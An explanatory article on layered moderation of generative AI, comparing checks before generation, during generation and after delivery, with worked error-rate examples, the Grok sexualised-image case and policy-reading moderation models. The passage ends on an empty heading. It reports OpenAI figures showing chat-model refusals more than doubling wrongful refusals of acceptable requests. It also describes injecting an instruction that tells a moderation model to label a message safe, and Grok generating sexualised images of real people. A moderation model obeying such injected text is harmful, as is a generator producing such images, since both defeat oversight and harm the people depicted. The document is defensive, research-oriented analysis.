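# Layered moderation of generative AI applications: checks before generation, during generation and after delivery

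## Three points at which a generative AI application can check content

A generative AI application, such as a chatbot or an image generator, uses a model to produce new text, pictures or video in response to a user's request. The companies that run these applications have written policies on which content and uses they do not allow, and enforcing those policies is called content moderation. In *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) read the policies of 14 such tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney. Thirteen of the 14 prohibited the same four broad kinds of content: content that harms people, content that infringes privacy or copyright, misleading content, and sexual or violent content.

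A company can check content before the model generates anything, while the model is producing a response, or after the user has received it. Timing matters mostly because a later check has more evidence to draw on, though it can prevent less harm.

### What the company knows at each point

Pre-moderation is any check or restriction that the company completes before the model starts generating. The company has the user's account, any uploaded files, and the prompt, which is the user's request. It doesn't have a response yet, so checking the prompt partly means predicting what the model will write. A request for a story about a poisoning could produce an ordinary crime scene or a usable recipe for poison, and the company may not be able to tell which from the wording.

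Real-time screening is automated checking of a response while the model produces it, or at least before the user sees all of it. At this stage, the check can examine the response together with the prompt that led to it, a pair called an exchange. The main limits of real-time screening are that it must be quick, because a user is waiting, and that it covers only the current conversation.

A post-moderation audit reviews exchanges after delivery to measure what got through, act on it and correct the rules. By then the company may have a history across sessions and accounts, and some violations are visible only in that history. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) gives the example of automated influence operations, in which single messages can look harmless but together break the rules. Because an audit comes too late to stop the exchanges it reviews, only pre-moderation and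 real-time screening count as blocking layers, which can stop content before delivery.

Findings from checks after delivery can also inform checks before generation. For example, if a company suspends an account because of a pattern in last month's activity, the suspension works as pre-moderation on every later prompt from that account.

### Where the words come from

The vocabulary of moderation is older than generative AI and came from people reading other people's posts. According to MeatballWiki's *PreemptiveModeration*, "moderator" first meant the host of a panel discussion, who passed on questions, managed the change of speakers and very rarely censored anyone. The term was first used online on Usenet, a network of discussion groups older than the web. Usenet Big-8 Management Board's *Moderated Newsgroups* explains that when someone posts to a moderated group, the server emails the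 message to a moderator, who deals with it before it appears.

The Society of Editors' *Moderation Guide* (2018), based on a survey of British news sites, defines pre-moderation as approval before publication and post-moderation as moderation after posting. Most of the large publishers used a hybrid called reactive moderation, in which moderators looked at a published comment after a reader reported it, a random check turned it up or a word filter caught it.

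Human approval before publication is slow. The UK Civil Service's *Moderation guidelines* (2015) set a goal of approving most blog comments within 24 hours on weekdays. The Society of Editors found that BBC News opened only five to ten stories a day to comments because of the resources moderation required. The International Press Institute (IPI) advises newsrooms that post-moderation may be enough where problematic posts are unlikely, and that comments need to appear quickly to keep a discussion lively.

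Social media companies had too many posts for people to approve each one, so they divided the work between software and human moderators. According to *The New Governors* (2018), a law review article on Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, software screened uploads just before publication, chiefly for material it could recognise reliably. One such tool, PhotoDNA, reduces an image to a numerical signature, or hash, and compares it with those of known child abuse images. Apart from a proactive search for terrorist content, human moderators reviewed almost everything else only after another user had flagged it.

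### What changes when the company's own model writes the content

Message boards and newspaper comment desks check posts that somebody else has already written. The operator of an AI tool must also judge the user's instructions and the responses to them, according to a University of Chicago summary of the study by Gao and colleagues. This splits the old category of "before publication" into two stages, one before the content exists and one after it exists but before the user has seen it.

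Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, note that generative AI systems now use automated filters of the kind long applied to user posts to keep content from being created or shown. They add that such filters have a history of wrongly flagging content by and about marginalized groups.

Responsibility is also less clear. A person who posts an insult chose its words, but the user of a generator has limited control over the randomness of its output and, as Gao and colleagues point out, may get undesired output unintentionally. Twelve of the 14 tools nonetheless held the user liable for the input, the output and the use of the output. There is a good practical reason to check both prompts and responses, since an acceptable prompt can lead to a response that breaks a rule and a bad prompt can lead to a harmless one.

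The biggest change from social media may be that nobody else sees the content and can report it. *The New Governors* reports that Facebook's users flagged more than a million items a day. In a private chat, only the person who received a response can report it, and someone who wanted forbidden content has no reason to. Users who did not want it can complain if they find out how, but Gao and colleagues found a general way to report bad output in the policies of only 5 of the 14 tools, while 6 described a channel for copyright complaints. Social media relied mostly on reactive moderation, but private generation gives companies few reports to act on, so they have to look for forbidden content themselves.

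Once a user publishes the result, bystanders can see and report it. OpenAI's video generator Sora had a public feed where users could report each other's videos. Under the rules in *Creating with Sora safely*, a video reached that feed only if its maker chose to share it. The app closed on 26 April 2026, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. More often, the content moves to another company's platform. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) examined 40 social media platforms and found that 25 explicitly applied their existing content rules to AI-generated posts. The other 15 platforms' existing rules also covered such posts but did not mention AI. These platforms can use reports from their users, but they have only the post and usually no record of the prompt.

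### Moderation and refusal training

Companies also train models to decline harmful requests. Gao and colleagues distinguish this training, which works inside the model, from guardrails outside it, but count both as moderation. The policies of five of the 14 tools described safety training. It is clearer to use "moderation" only for the outside guardrails, because the two methods work differently. Refusal training changes the model before release and so affects its responses in general, while outside guardrails examine the input and output of a particular exchange. An operator can adjust or remove an outside filter without retraining anything, and can log each of its decisions.

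A user often cannot tell whether the model or a filter denied a request. Gao and colleagues cite a total of over 250,000 requests for images of political campaigns that ChatGPT denied before the 2024 US election, but that total alone does not separate denials by the model from denials by a filter.

OpenAI measured the effect of filters and chat model refusals separately for the image generator it released in March 2025. External testers tried to get forbidden images out of it, and the company turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares the system with and without refusals by the chat model. With only the prompt and output filters running, the system avoided violating output in 95.5% of cases and avoided refusing acceptable requests in 94.1%. Adding the chat model's refusals raised the first figure to 97.1% and cut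 the second to 85.6%. The refusals therefore removed about a third of the violations that the filters had missed, but more than doubled the wrongful refusals, from 5.9% to 14.4%. A company that tested only its filters would miss this increase. The test consisted of hard cases, so the increase is probably smaller in everyday use.

A safeguard's name does not reliably show when the check runs. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety document for a later image generator, lists "upstream refusals" among the safeguards. These are policy checks that a language model runs on a request before it reaches the image model. They count as pre-moderation because they finish before image generation starts.

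### Three cases that test the definitions

Many applications send each prompt to a moderation API, an online service that returns a score for how likely the prompt is to break a rule. Vendors often call this real-time moderation, because the score comes back while the user waits. The phrase now has a very broad meaning. TechTarget's *6 types of AI content moderation and how they work* applies "real time" even to the scanning of posts that are already public, and Anthropic classes the matching of uploaded images against known abuse material as real-time detection. A check's speed is a poor guide to what it can catch. A prompt classifier that runs before generation has only the prompt to examine, however fast it is, so it belongs to pre-moderation.

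A check counts as screening before generation only if it finishes before the application starts generating. If the application generates while it waits for the score, part of a response may already exist when the score arrives. Acting on the score then means cutting that response off, which is real-time screening.

A check on a finished video that the company has not yet released counts as real-time screening under the second half of the definition, because the check examines the output itself and the user has not seen all of it. This case is harder to classify because generation is over, so "while the model produces it" does not fit. A newspaper editor would have called the check pre-moderation, since approval comes before anyone sees the item, but a check on a prompt also comes before anyone sees the video and cannot examine it. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes a monitoring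 model and other classifiers that examined each video after generation and could block it. According to Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines*, customers of Google's video model Veo who receive fewer videos than they requested can infer that a filter has held back some of the output, while an error message means that a filter has stopped the input.

Gao and colleagues found that tools may remove or blur problematic output after generating it. Whether this is real-time screening or part of auditing after delivery depends on how much the user had already received. A chatbot usually displays its response piece by piece, and a check that interrupts it halfway is real-time screening, even if the application also deletes the text already shown. If the whole response was on the screen before the check finished, withdrawing it is part of auditing. The user may have read or copied the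 text by then. A company that counts such cases as blocked will overstate what its blocking layers achieve.

### Measuring how often a check is wrong

*Governing Online Speech* (Douek, 2021) argues that the scale of online speech makes enforcing rules a matter of probability, with some error unavoidable. The same is true of checks on generated content. A typical automated check uses a classifier, a model that scores content for how likely it is to break a rule. The company sets a threshold, and the application flags any item that scores above it. Depending on its design, the application then blocks the item or passes it on for a closer look.

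A check's detection rate, or recall, is the share of violating items that it flags. Its false-positive rate is the share of acceptable items that it flags. Prevalence, a property of the traffic rather than the check, is the share of all items that break a rule. Together, these three quantities determine precision, the share of flagged items that break a rule.

Take an application with 1,000,000 exchanges a day, of which 1,000 break a rule. Prevalence is 0.1%. Give it a single check with a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. In one day the check produces these results:

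| | Breaks a rule | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 950 divided by 10,940, or about 9%. For every violation that the check catches, it flags more than ten exchanges that were fine. This happens even though the check is right about 99% of all exchanges, because the acceptable ones outnumber the violations by 999 to 1, and 1% of a very large group is still a large group. (Overall accuracy is a nearly useless measure at this prevalence. A check that never flagged anything would score 99.9%.)

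With d for the detection rate, f for the false-positive rate and p for prevalence, the general formula is:

precision = (d × p) / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

The same classifier would have a precision of 99% if half the items broke a rule, as they might in a test set.

Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate but lets more violations through. For half of the flags to be correct while the check still catches 950 violations, the false-positive rate would have to be just under 0.1%, about a tenth of the present rate. Suppose a stricter setting gave 80% detection and a 0.1% false-positive rate. The check would flag 800 violations and 999 acceptable exchanges, so precision would rise to about 44%, but missed violations would increase from 50 to 200. Whether that is an improvement depends on what happens after a flag. If flagged exchanges are blocked automatically, 9,990 wrongful flags a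 day are a serious burden on users. If a flag only triggers a more careful second check, the lower threshold may well be the better choice.

Human reporters are imprecise too. According to *The New Governors*, the vast majority of items that Facebook users flagged broke no rule, and users often flagged them because of a quarrel or a difference of opinion.

The rates in the example are close to what developers publish. For violence and gore, OpenAI reported that Sora 2's safeguards stopped 95.10% of unsafe output and allowed 97.00% of benign output, which implies a false-positive rate of 3%. In the example's traffic, these rates would produce 29,970 wrongful flags a day and a precision of about 3%. These figures are not an estimate for Sora, because OpenAI built the test from adversarial prompts, and its benign items probably resemble unsafe requests more than an ordinary request for a birthday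 video does.

OpenAI warns that its tests of ChatGPT Images 2.5 do not represent how often such prompts arise in real traffic, because it wrote the prompts to produce violations. In that test, 1.09% of the prompts to the GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst model resulted in the user seeing a violating image. That share is small partly because 77.0% of the prompts led to safe images anyway. The safeguards stopped about 95% of the rest. Tests like these can estimate a detection rate, at least for the attacks that the testers thought of, but a company has to estimate prevalence from its real traffic, usually by auditing a sample.

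### One company's pipeline

In August 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described its full set of safeguards, much of which comes before any moderation. The company writes a usage policy, and outside experts in fields such as terrorism and child safety test it against the model's responses to difficult prompts. During the 2024 US election, Anthropic and one such partner, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, examined when Claude might give outdated information, and Anthropic added a banner that sent people with election questions to a current source. The safeguards staff also help decide what the model should be trained to decline, and they test each new model before release.

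Some restrictions on a deployed model apply before generation. Anthropic compares hashes of uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material and blocks fraudulent attempts to create accounts. When pre-launch tests suggested that a tool for operating computers could make spam easier to produce, the company added an option to disable the tool for accounts that showed signs of misuse.

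Anthropic's classifiers check both prompts and responses. They are Claude models that Anthropic has prompted or fine-tuned for the task, and several can run at once, each for a particular type of harm. If a classifier finds that a user may be trying to generate malware, the system can steer the response by adding instructions to the system prompt, the operator's standing text that accompanies the conversation. In a narrow set of cases, it stops the response altogether. An outside check triggers the steering, but its success depends on how well training has taught the model to follow the added instructions. Anthropic gives no detection or false-positive rates for these checks, so its account is more useful for understanding how a pipeline fits together than for judging how much it catches.

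After delivery, Anthropic groups conversations into broad topics to see how people use its models. To monitor computer use and possible cyberattacks, it summarises individual interactions, then analyses the summaries together to find accounts whose conduct is worrying only when viewed as a whole. Investigators also compare unusual account activity with outside reports of threats. An account may then receive a warning or, in severe cases, lose access. When harmful outputs come to light, Anthropic can also adjust the system prompts of models already in use, or update the reward models, which score responses during training, so that later versions respond differently.

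## Checks made before anything is generated

Pre-moderation begins before users type a prompt, when a company decides which features to build. An application that cannot edit photographs of people needs no check for abusive edits of them. Leaving out a feature avoids having to guess what a user intends, but it also prevents harmless uses, such as restoring a wedding photo. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, advises considering misuse from the earliest possible stage to avoid having to add safeguards to an already complex product.

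### Who may use a feature

A company can also limit a feature to some users. It might require payment or proof of age, or switch the feature off for accounts that have misused it, as Anthropic can with its computer-use tool. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) describes a restriction of this kind that OpenAI announced for ChatGPT in November 2026. When a user tries to find child sexual abuse material, ChatGPT displays a warning that explains the consequences and says where to find help. OpenAI removes the conversation and pauses the user's access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to a longer restriction, closure of the account or a report to the authorities. During the pause, even a harmless prompt gets no answer, because the restriction is based on the account's history.

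Age checks keep children away from features meant for adults. A user can easily invent a date of birth. An identity document or a facial age estimate is harder to fake, but the company then has to collect sensitive data about adults too. Even a good method fails if the application does not apply the result everywhere. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), a case record from the British online safety regulator Ofcom, reports that in certain circumstances users who had not proved their age could still open pornography behind the social network X's age gate. X corrected this after Ofcom raised it. That gate controlled viewing, but an age limit on a generator could fail in the same way.

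An age check also protects only the tool's user. Ofcom (2026) reports a fine against a "nudification" site, which uses AI to make clothed people in photos appear naked, for lacking robust age checks. Better checks would have kept children off the site but would not have protected the people in the photos.

### Fingerprints of known abuse images

When a user uploads an image, the company can compare its hash, or fingerprint, with a list of hashes of known child abuse images. Matching tools use perceptual hashes, which small edits to the picture change only slightly. An ordinary file hash can miss even slightly altered copies, because changing a single pixel changes the whole hash.

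To compute a very simple perceptual hash, the software shrinks the picture to an 8 by 8 grid and removes the colour. It works out the average brightness of the 64 squares, then writes a 1 for each square that is brighter than average and a 0 for each of the rest. Resizing or compressing the picture barely affects which squares are brighter than average, so most of the 64 digits stay the same. To check an upload, the software counts the digits that differ between its hash and each hash on the list. It reports a match if any pair is close enough, for example with no more than 10 differences.

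The permitted number of differences is a threshold like any other. If unrelated pictures produced random digits, two of them would differ in 10 or fewer places about once in 100 million comparisons. But the software compares each upload with every fingerprint on the list. If the list held a million, about 1% of innocent uploads would match one by chance. Real pictures are not random, so this toy version would probably do worse. PhotoDNA and similar tools use more elaborate fingerprints, which allow far fewer chance matches. The company can run the check with only the list of fingerprints, without storing any abuse images.

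Matching recognises only images that someone has already found, verified and added to the list. ROOST, which develops free safety software, points out in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that newly created material cannot match an existing hash. This seriously limits matching for generative AI, because a generator makes a new image every time. Matching can stop a user from uploading a known abuse image for the model to alter, but it cannot recognise a new image that the model produces, and it will not flag an ordinary holiday photo of a child that a user wants the model to sexualise.

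### OpenAI's tool for detecting new abuse images

Companies use classifiers to look for abuse images that are not on any list of known images. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* says the company matches hashes and also runs uploads through a classifier from Thorn, a child safety organisation. Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety* describes the same two checks for its video generator, along with classifiers that look for attempts to create such material.

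On 16 November 2026 OpenAI released an image classifier, free to organisations it approves. According to ROOST, an applicant must have a way to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US organisation that receives such reports. NCMEC helped OpenAI train and evaluate the classifier on restricted data from past cases. The classifier estimates whether an image shows abuse and separately signals whether it may be AI-generated. A company can run it on uploads (pre-moderation) or on a generator's output before delivery (real-time screening).

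In a test on user-uploaded images, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. Suppose the old tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 200 showed abuse. The new one would flag about 520, including about 200 abusive ones, so precision would rise from 20% to about 38%. Reviewers would have much less innocent material to review. The comparison does not show that the new tool misses fewer abusive images, because it finds about as many as the old one.

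Newsroom America also gives results from early users. Reviewers at fal, a company that hosts generative models, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new abuse material. At invideo AI, a video company, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. These figures may be compatible, since fal counted only high-confidence flags and invideo AI counted bans rather than confirmations. SafetyKit, a moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

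OpenAI (2026) released the tool with a model card, a document that reports how a model was built and how well it performs. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, pointed out a large racial gap in its results. The main signal flagged about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black people, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. If the test images resemble those the classifier handles in use, it protects Black children considerably less well.

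Other makers of such classifiers publish no model cards, so nobody can tell whether their tools do better. Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for disclosing the gap and expect the company to find the cause. One of them, Camille François, works at ROOST, which built support for the classifier into its software. ROOST says the classifier is also weaker on images of the youngest children, and that OpenAI has not tested it on video.

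### Word lists and prompt checks

The oldest check on a prompt is a list of forbidden words and phrases. The software blocks any request that contains one. This takes little computing power and is almost instant, and a company can add a term within minutes. It works best for terms with hardly any innocent use, such as the code words of a particular criminal community.

Most words can appear in both harmless and harmful requests. A blocklist that contains "breast" blocks a nurse who wants a leaflet about cancer screening, but someone who wants a nude can describe one without using the word. Misspellings, slang and other languages also get around a list, and every term a company adds to catch them can block more ordinary requests.

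A prompt classifier scores the request as a whole, so it can distinguish a screening leaflet from a request for pornography. It also handles rewording better because it does not need an exact term. The application can then block the request or change it before the generator receives it. For example, it might add "adult" and "fully clothed" to a request for a picture of a person on a beach, or replace a celebrity's name with a general description. Anthropic similarly adds instructions when a classifier flags possible misuse, but leaves the user's own words unchanged.

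Rewriting prompts spares many users a refusal, but it can give them something they did not ask for without telling them why. It can even spoil an acceptable request, for example by replacing children with adults when a historian asks for a picture of child labourers in a Victorian mill.

Checking a harmless request for a woman on a beach cannot reveal that the generator is about to produce a nude, and the user's intention is even harder to determine. Suppose 1,000 people ask how much of a common painkiller is dangerous, and five of them want to hurt someone. The rest are nurses, worried parents and crime novelists. If they all use the same words, a prompt classifier gives them all the same score, so no threshold separates the five from the rest. Unless the company has other information, it has to answer everyone or refuse everyone. A hospital account would help identify the nurses, but the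 novelists have no comparable credential, and a parent with a sick child has no time to provide one. An appeal might correct a wrongful refusal, but probably not before the parent needs the answer.

### Testing the policy itself

A check can only enforce the policy the company has written, and that policy may overlook a harm. Anthropic tests for such gaps with outside experts, a process it calls policy vulnerability testing. It uses the findings in its policy, model training and classifiers. To decide how much a possible harm matters, Anthropic considers how likely and widespread it is, and whether it is physical, psychological, economic or societal, or affects people's autonomy.

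A test of this kind led to Claude's 2024 election banner, which pointed users to sources such as TurboVote, a voter information service. The problem was outdated answers, which a filter could hardly have caught. A prompt filter has no reason to act on a question about voter registration, and a content classifier may find nothing harmful in an answer that was correct when the model was trained. Claude was already in public use, so the test came before the election but after the product's launch.

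Anthropic tested its computer-use tool before launch and found a risk of spam. In response, the company added an option to disable the tool, developed new ways to detect misuse, and added protection against prompt injection, in which a web page or file contains instructions to the model that the user did not write. Anthropic does not credit outside experts with finding the risk or report how much spam the measures prevented. The example therefore shows that testing can change a product before release, but not how much it reduces harm.

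### The Grok case

Grok is a chatbot built into X. Its developer, Elon Musk's xAI, has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI), a subsidiary of SpaceX. Grok's image generation and editing features reached all users in December 2025, according to a lawsuit by the state of Virginia described in the Associated Press article *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026).

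Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in The New York Times, in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, that from late December users flooded Grok's account on X with requests to alter real photos of women and children. The account posted the results publicly. SpaceDaily quotes two typical requests, "put her in a bikini" and "remove her clothes". A word list could catch the second, but the first contains no word that a company would sensibly forbid, and it is harmless if a woman sends it with a photo of herself.

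X had apparently not treated the feature as a serious risk. EU law requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites a press report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

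### How many images Grok made

Three groups estimated the scale, each from a different sample. Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the non-profit AI Forensics, used about 50,000 mentions of Grok's account and 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. People in minimal attire appeared in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. Someone appeared to be 18 or younger in 2% of the images.

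AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) explains that Google's Gemini model judged age, so the 2% figure calls for caution. If Gemini misclassified just 1% of adult images as images of minors, those errors would account for about half of the total. The figure also includes people who are exactly 18, and it does not show how many of the images were sexual.

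The New York Times estimated the number of sexualised images of women at 1.8 million or more. A syndicated version of its article, *Musk's AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*, says the reporters used two AI models to analyse 525,000 images that Grok posted between 1 and 7 January.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit, made a higher estimate of three million sexualised images. In a random sample of 20,000 images, it found almost 13,000 that were sexualised, according to Indicator's *YouTube CEO promises to tackle AI slop*. It then applied that share, about 65%, to everything Grok had generated over about 11 days. According to heise online's *Analyses*, CCDH used AI to help analyse its sample and counted men and children as well as women, which may explain much of the difference from the newspaper's deliberately cautious figure.

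CCDH also estimated that 23,000 of the images appeared to show children. Its figures imply about 4.6 million images in total, so the 23,000 would correspond to roughly 100 images in the sample. Chance alone could make that estimate about 20% too high or too low, not counting mistakes in judging age. Vergnolle treats the estimate as a minimum, stating that Grok generated "at least" 23,000 abuse images. Similarly, OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) describes all three million images as non-consensual, although a picture alone does not show whether the person in it agreed. Still, even the lowest estimate is well over a million images within a couple of weeks.

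### What X restricted in January

After Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans and other countries began to investigate, Grok stopped letting non-paying users generate or edit images. This access rule was a poor fit for the problem, because a paying user may still lack the consent of the person in the photo. Virginia argues in its lawsuit that the change did not stop the abuse and "simply made that generation profitable".

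By 15 January X had told Ofcom that it had introduced measures to prevent Grok's account from creating intimate images of people. The measures seem to have had an effect on the platform. *AI-Generated Image Abuse*, AI Forensics' follow-up to the first report, found that the share the group was tracking had fallen below 10% on 13 and 14 January. The New York Times found that Grok now largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Whatever method X used to enforce it, a rule about one garment has much the same weakness as a word list.

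The restrictions also did not cover Grok's own website and app, where AI Forensics found far more explicit images, including full nudity and sexual acts. On 19 January the group was still finding Grok-generated images of people it suspected were minors. Virginia also alleges that users openly shared prompts to get around the limits and that Musk's companies were slow to respond. SpaceXSI replied that it had promptly tightened its protections, and that when users try to break them, it acts against their accounts and notifies the police.

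### Whether later checks could have made up for it

An audit could not have protected the people in these photos, even though a common argument for having several layers is that one can make up for the gaps in another. Grok posted its images in public, so colleagues or classmates could see and copy them before anyone at X reviewed them. Suspending an account afterwards could only prevent that user from creating more images. At the peak, according to The New York Times, Grok created nearly 600,000 images a day, or about 25,000 an hour. If half of them broke a rule and X removed each one exactly an hour after it appeared, about 12,500 forbidden images would still have been public at any given moment.

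Before Grok posted an image, a real-time check could have compared it with the original photo and detected that a clothed person was now in underwear. That is better evidence than the words of the prompt. X needed an effective blocking layer, and this check on the output could have been one, so the Grok case does not support the strong claim that only a check before generation would have worked.

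Neither the prompt nor the finished image reveals whether a person consented to an edit. The company can refuse all edits that put real people in revealing clothes, or it can ask for some proof that the person agreed. It has to choose in advance, because a later check can only enforce that decision. Consent is irrelevant for images of children, and Rodriguez and colleagues note that merely possessing abuse images is a crime in most places. A company therefore has a strong reason to stop the request before such an image exists, even if an output check would have caught it.

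### The legal responses

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. Under the UK's Online Safety Act, a platform must assess the risk of illegal content before significantly changing its service, and must take proportionate steps to prevent users from encountering such content. On 14 October, Ofcom said that the case remained open but now focused on illegal content. It set aside the duties concerning children's access to harmful content, without making findings on them, because X had fixed a fault in its age gate that was not directly connected with the reports about Grok. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

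The Act leaves gaps where generation is private. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the Act covers a chatbot only if the service lets users interact with one another, offers search or produces pornographic material, so many chatbots fall partly or wholly outside it. Ofcom (2026) warned in September that technology companies had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes on the platforms where they spread.

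In the United States, Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies on 23 November under their consumer protection laws. Virginia alleges, among other things, that X made false or misleading statements in January about its changes to image editing, since users could still make such images through the separate app and website. The state also objects to Grok's published system prompt, which instructed the model to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean that someone is underage. These words can indeed refer to adults, which is one reason word lists work badly, but assuming that they do is a risky default for a tool that edits photos of strangers. Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

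According to Vergnolle, the European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires the annual risk reports, and had not reached a decision by 3 December. A separate EU ban on nudification tools began to apply on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026) describes two additions to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices. One covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and the other covers child abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

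The ban applies to the AI system itself, whereas the British duties concern what users encounter on a platform. Kitson (2026) explains in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that a provider may not put a system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against such material, for example safe prompt design or abuse detection. Vergnolle doubts that another prohibition is the best answer while regulators have yet to enforce the existing rules vigorously. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU one day after the ban took effect, though that is too early to judge how well regulators will enforce it.

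## How an automated check decides what breaks a rule

The same software can check a prompt, a response or a past conversation for rule violations. Developers build it in two main ways. They can train a classifier, which infers the rule from examples that people have labelled, or use a policy-reading model, which receives the written policy with each item and uses reasoning to decide whether the item breaks it.

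### Learning a rule from examples

To train a classifier, a developer collects thousands of items, and people label each one as acceptable or breaking a rule. The training software runs the classifier on an item, compares the classifier's score with the label, and adjusts it to reduce the difference. After many repetitions, the classifier can score items that were not in the collection. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that such a classifier "never actually sees the safety policy" and has to infer it from what the forbidden examples have in common.

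Trained classifiers are usually fast and take little compute. But a company that changes its policy has to relabel examples and retrain the classifier, and the classifier may learn a pattern nobody intended. If most of the training examples containing the word "gay" are insults, the word will raise an item's score.

OpenAI's moderation API returns a flag for the whole item and a score between 0 and 1 for each category, such as harassment or violence. The company's developer guide, *Moderation*, suggests starting with the flag, then using the categories and scores for logging or human review. It warns that a refusal can also trigger a flag, perhaps because a refusal to explain how to build a weapon still mentions the weapon.

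Developers can also request the scores together with a generated response. The model generates as usual, and OpenAI tells developers to review the scores before showing the output to the user. This is real-time screening, even though one set of scores is for the prompt.

OpenAI's moderation API can flag an item that scores below 0.5. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a user shared the scores of an image that the API had flagged for violence at about 0.35. The user wanted to stop losing harmless pictures that happened to include a skull or a weapon. An application can set its own threshold, but this doesn't always make the check more lenient. A tool from Mozilla.ai, documented in *openai moderation*, rejects an item if OpenAI flags it or if its highest score exceeds the developer's threshold. Since either condition is enough, the threshold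 can only make the check stricter. To let the harmless pictures through, the user would have to ignore OpenAI's flag and use only the scores.

### Reading the written policy

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a policy-reading model in two sizes that anyone can download and run. OpenAI developed it from an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained on labelling tasks by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. The training teaches the model how to apply a policy, and the operator supplies the policy with each item. OpenAI recommends this approach for new or changing harms, subtle questions, and companies that have too few examples to train a good classifier.

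OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends that a policy contain instructions, definitions, criteria and a few short examples close to the boundary between allowed and prohibited content. The policy should avoid words such as "generally" and state which rule takes priority when two conflict. Early testing suggested that policies of 400 to 600 tokens, or roughly 300 to 450 English words, work best. The model can handle several policies at once, but each extra one makes it slightly less accurate.

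Guard models such as Llama Guard are language models that moderate content using built-in categories, without relying on a policy from the operator. In this respect they are closer to trained classifiers, although they may output their results in words.

### One borderline message

Suppose a chatbot user asks: "Write a text to my sister's ex. Tell him that if he comes to her house again, he'll be sorry." This could be a threat of violence, or a worried sibling's way of saying that the family will call the police. A trained classifier might return these scores, which are invented for illustration:

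| Category | Score |
|---|---:|
| Harassment | 0.46 |
| Threatening harassment | 0.41 |
| Violence | 0.28 |
| Hate | 0.01 |

The message passes if the threshold for every category is 0.5, but if it is 0.4, the application flags the message for harassment and threatening harassment. The lower threshold also flags every other message that scores between 0.4 and 0.5, such as a line of dialogue for a thriller. The scores do not show which words mattered or what the user could have written instead.

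The company writes two rules for the policy-reading model. Rule T1 forbids messages that threaten a real person with physical harm, even by hinting. Rule T2 allows a firm demand to stay away and a warning of lawful action. The model might label the message a T1 violation with medium confidence and output the explanation that "he'll be sorry" hints at harm to a real person without mentioning any lawful consequence.

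If the company finds this too strict, it can add a sentence to T1 saying that a vague warning counts as a threat only if it mentions violence or a weapon. The model should then allow the message, with no retraining. To get the same change from the trained classifier, the company would have to relabel its examples of vague warnings and train again.

The explanation makes a verdict easier to question, but it does not prove that the model applied the rule properly. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the model's reasoning can contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy it was given.

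A policy-reading model can follow instructions, which also gives it a weakness that a simple classifier lacks. Whoever writes a message could add a sentence telling the model to label the message as safe. OpenAI ran a related test in a chat setting, in which a user tried to make the model produce a phrase that the system message forbade. The smaller safeguard model resisted 51.2% of the time, compared with 63.9% for the ordinary model it was built from. For the larger pair, the figures were 72.8% and 78.0%. Resistance may differ when the model classifies content, but a company should test for it before relying on the verdicts.

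### How accurately gpt-oss-safeguard applies a policy

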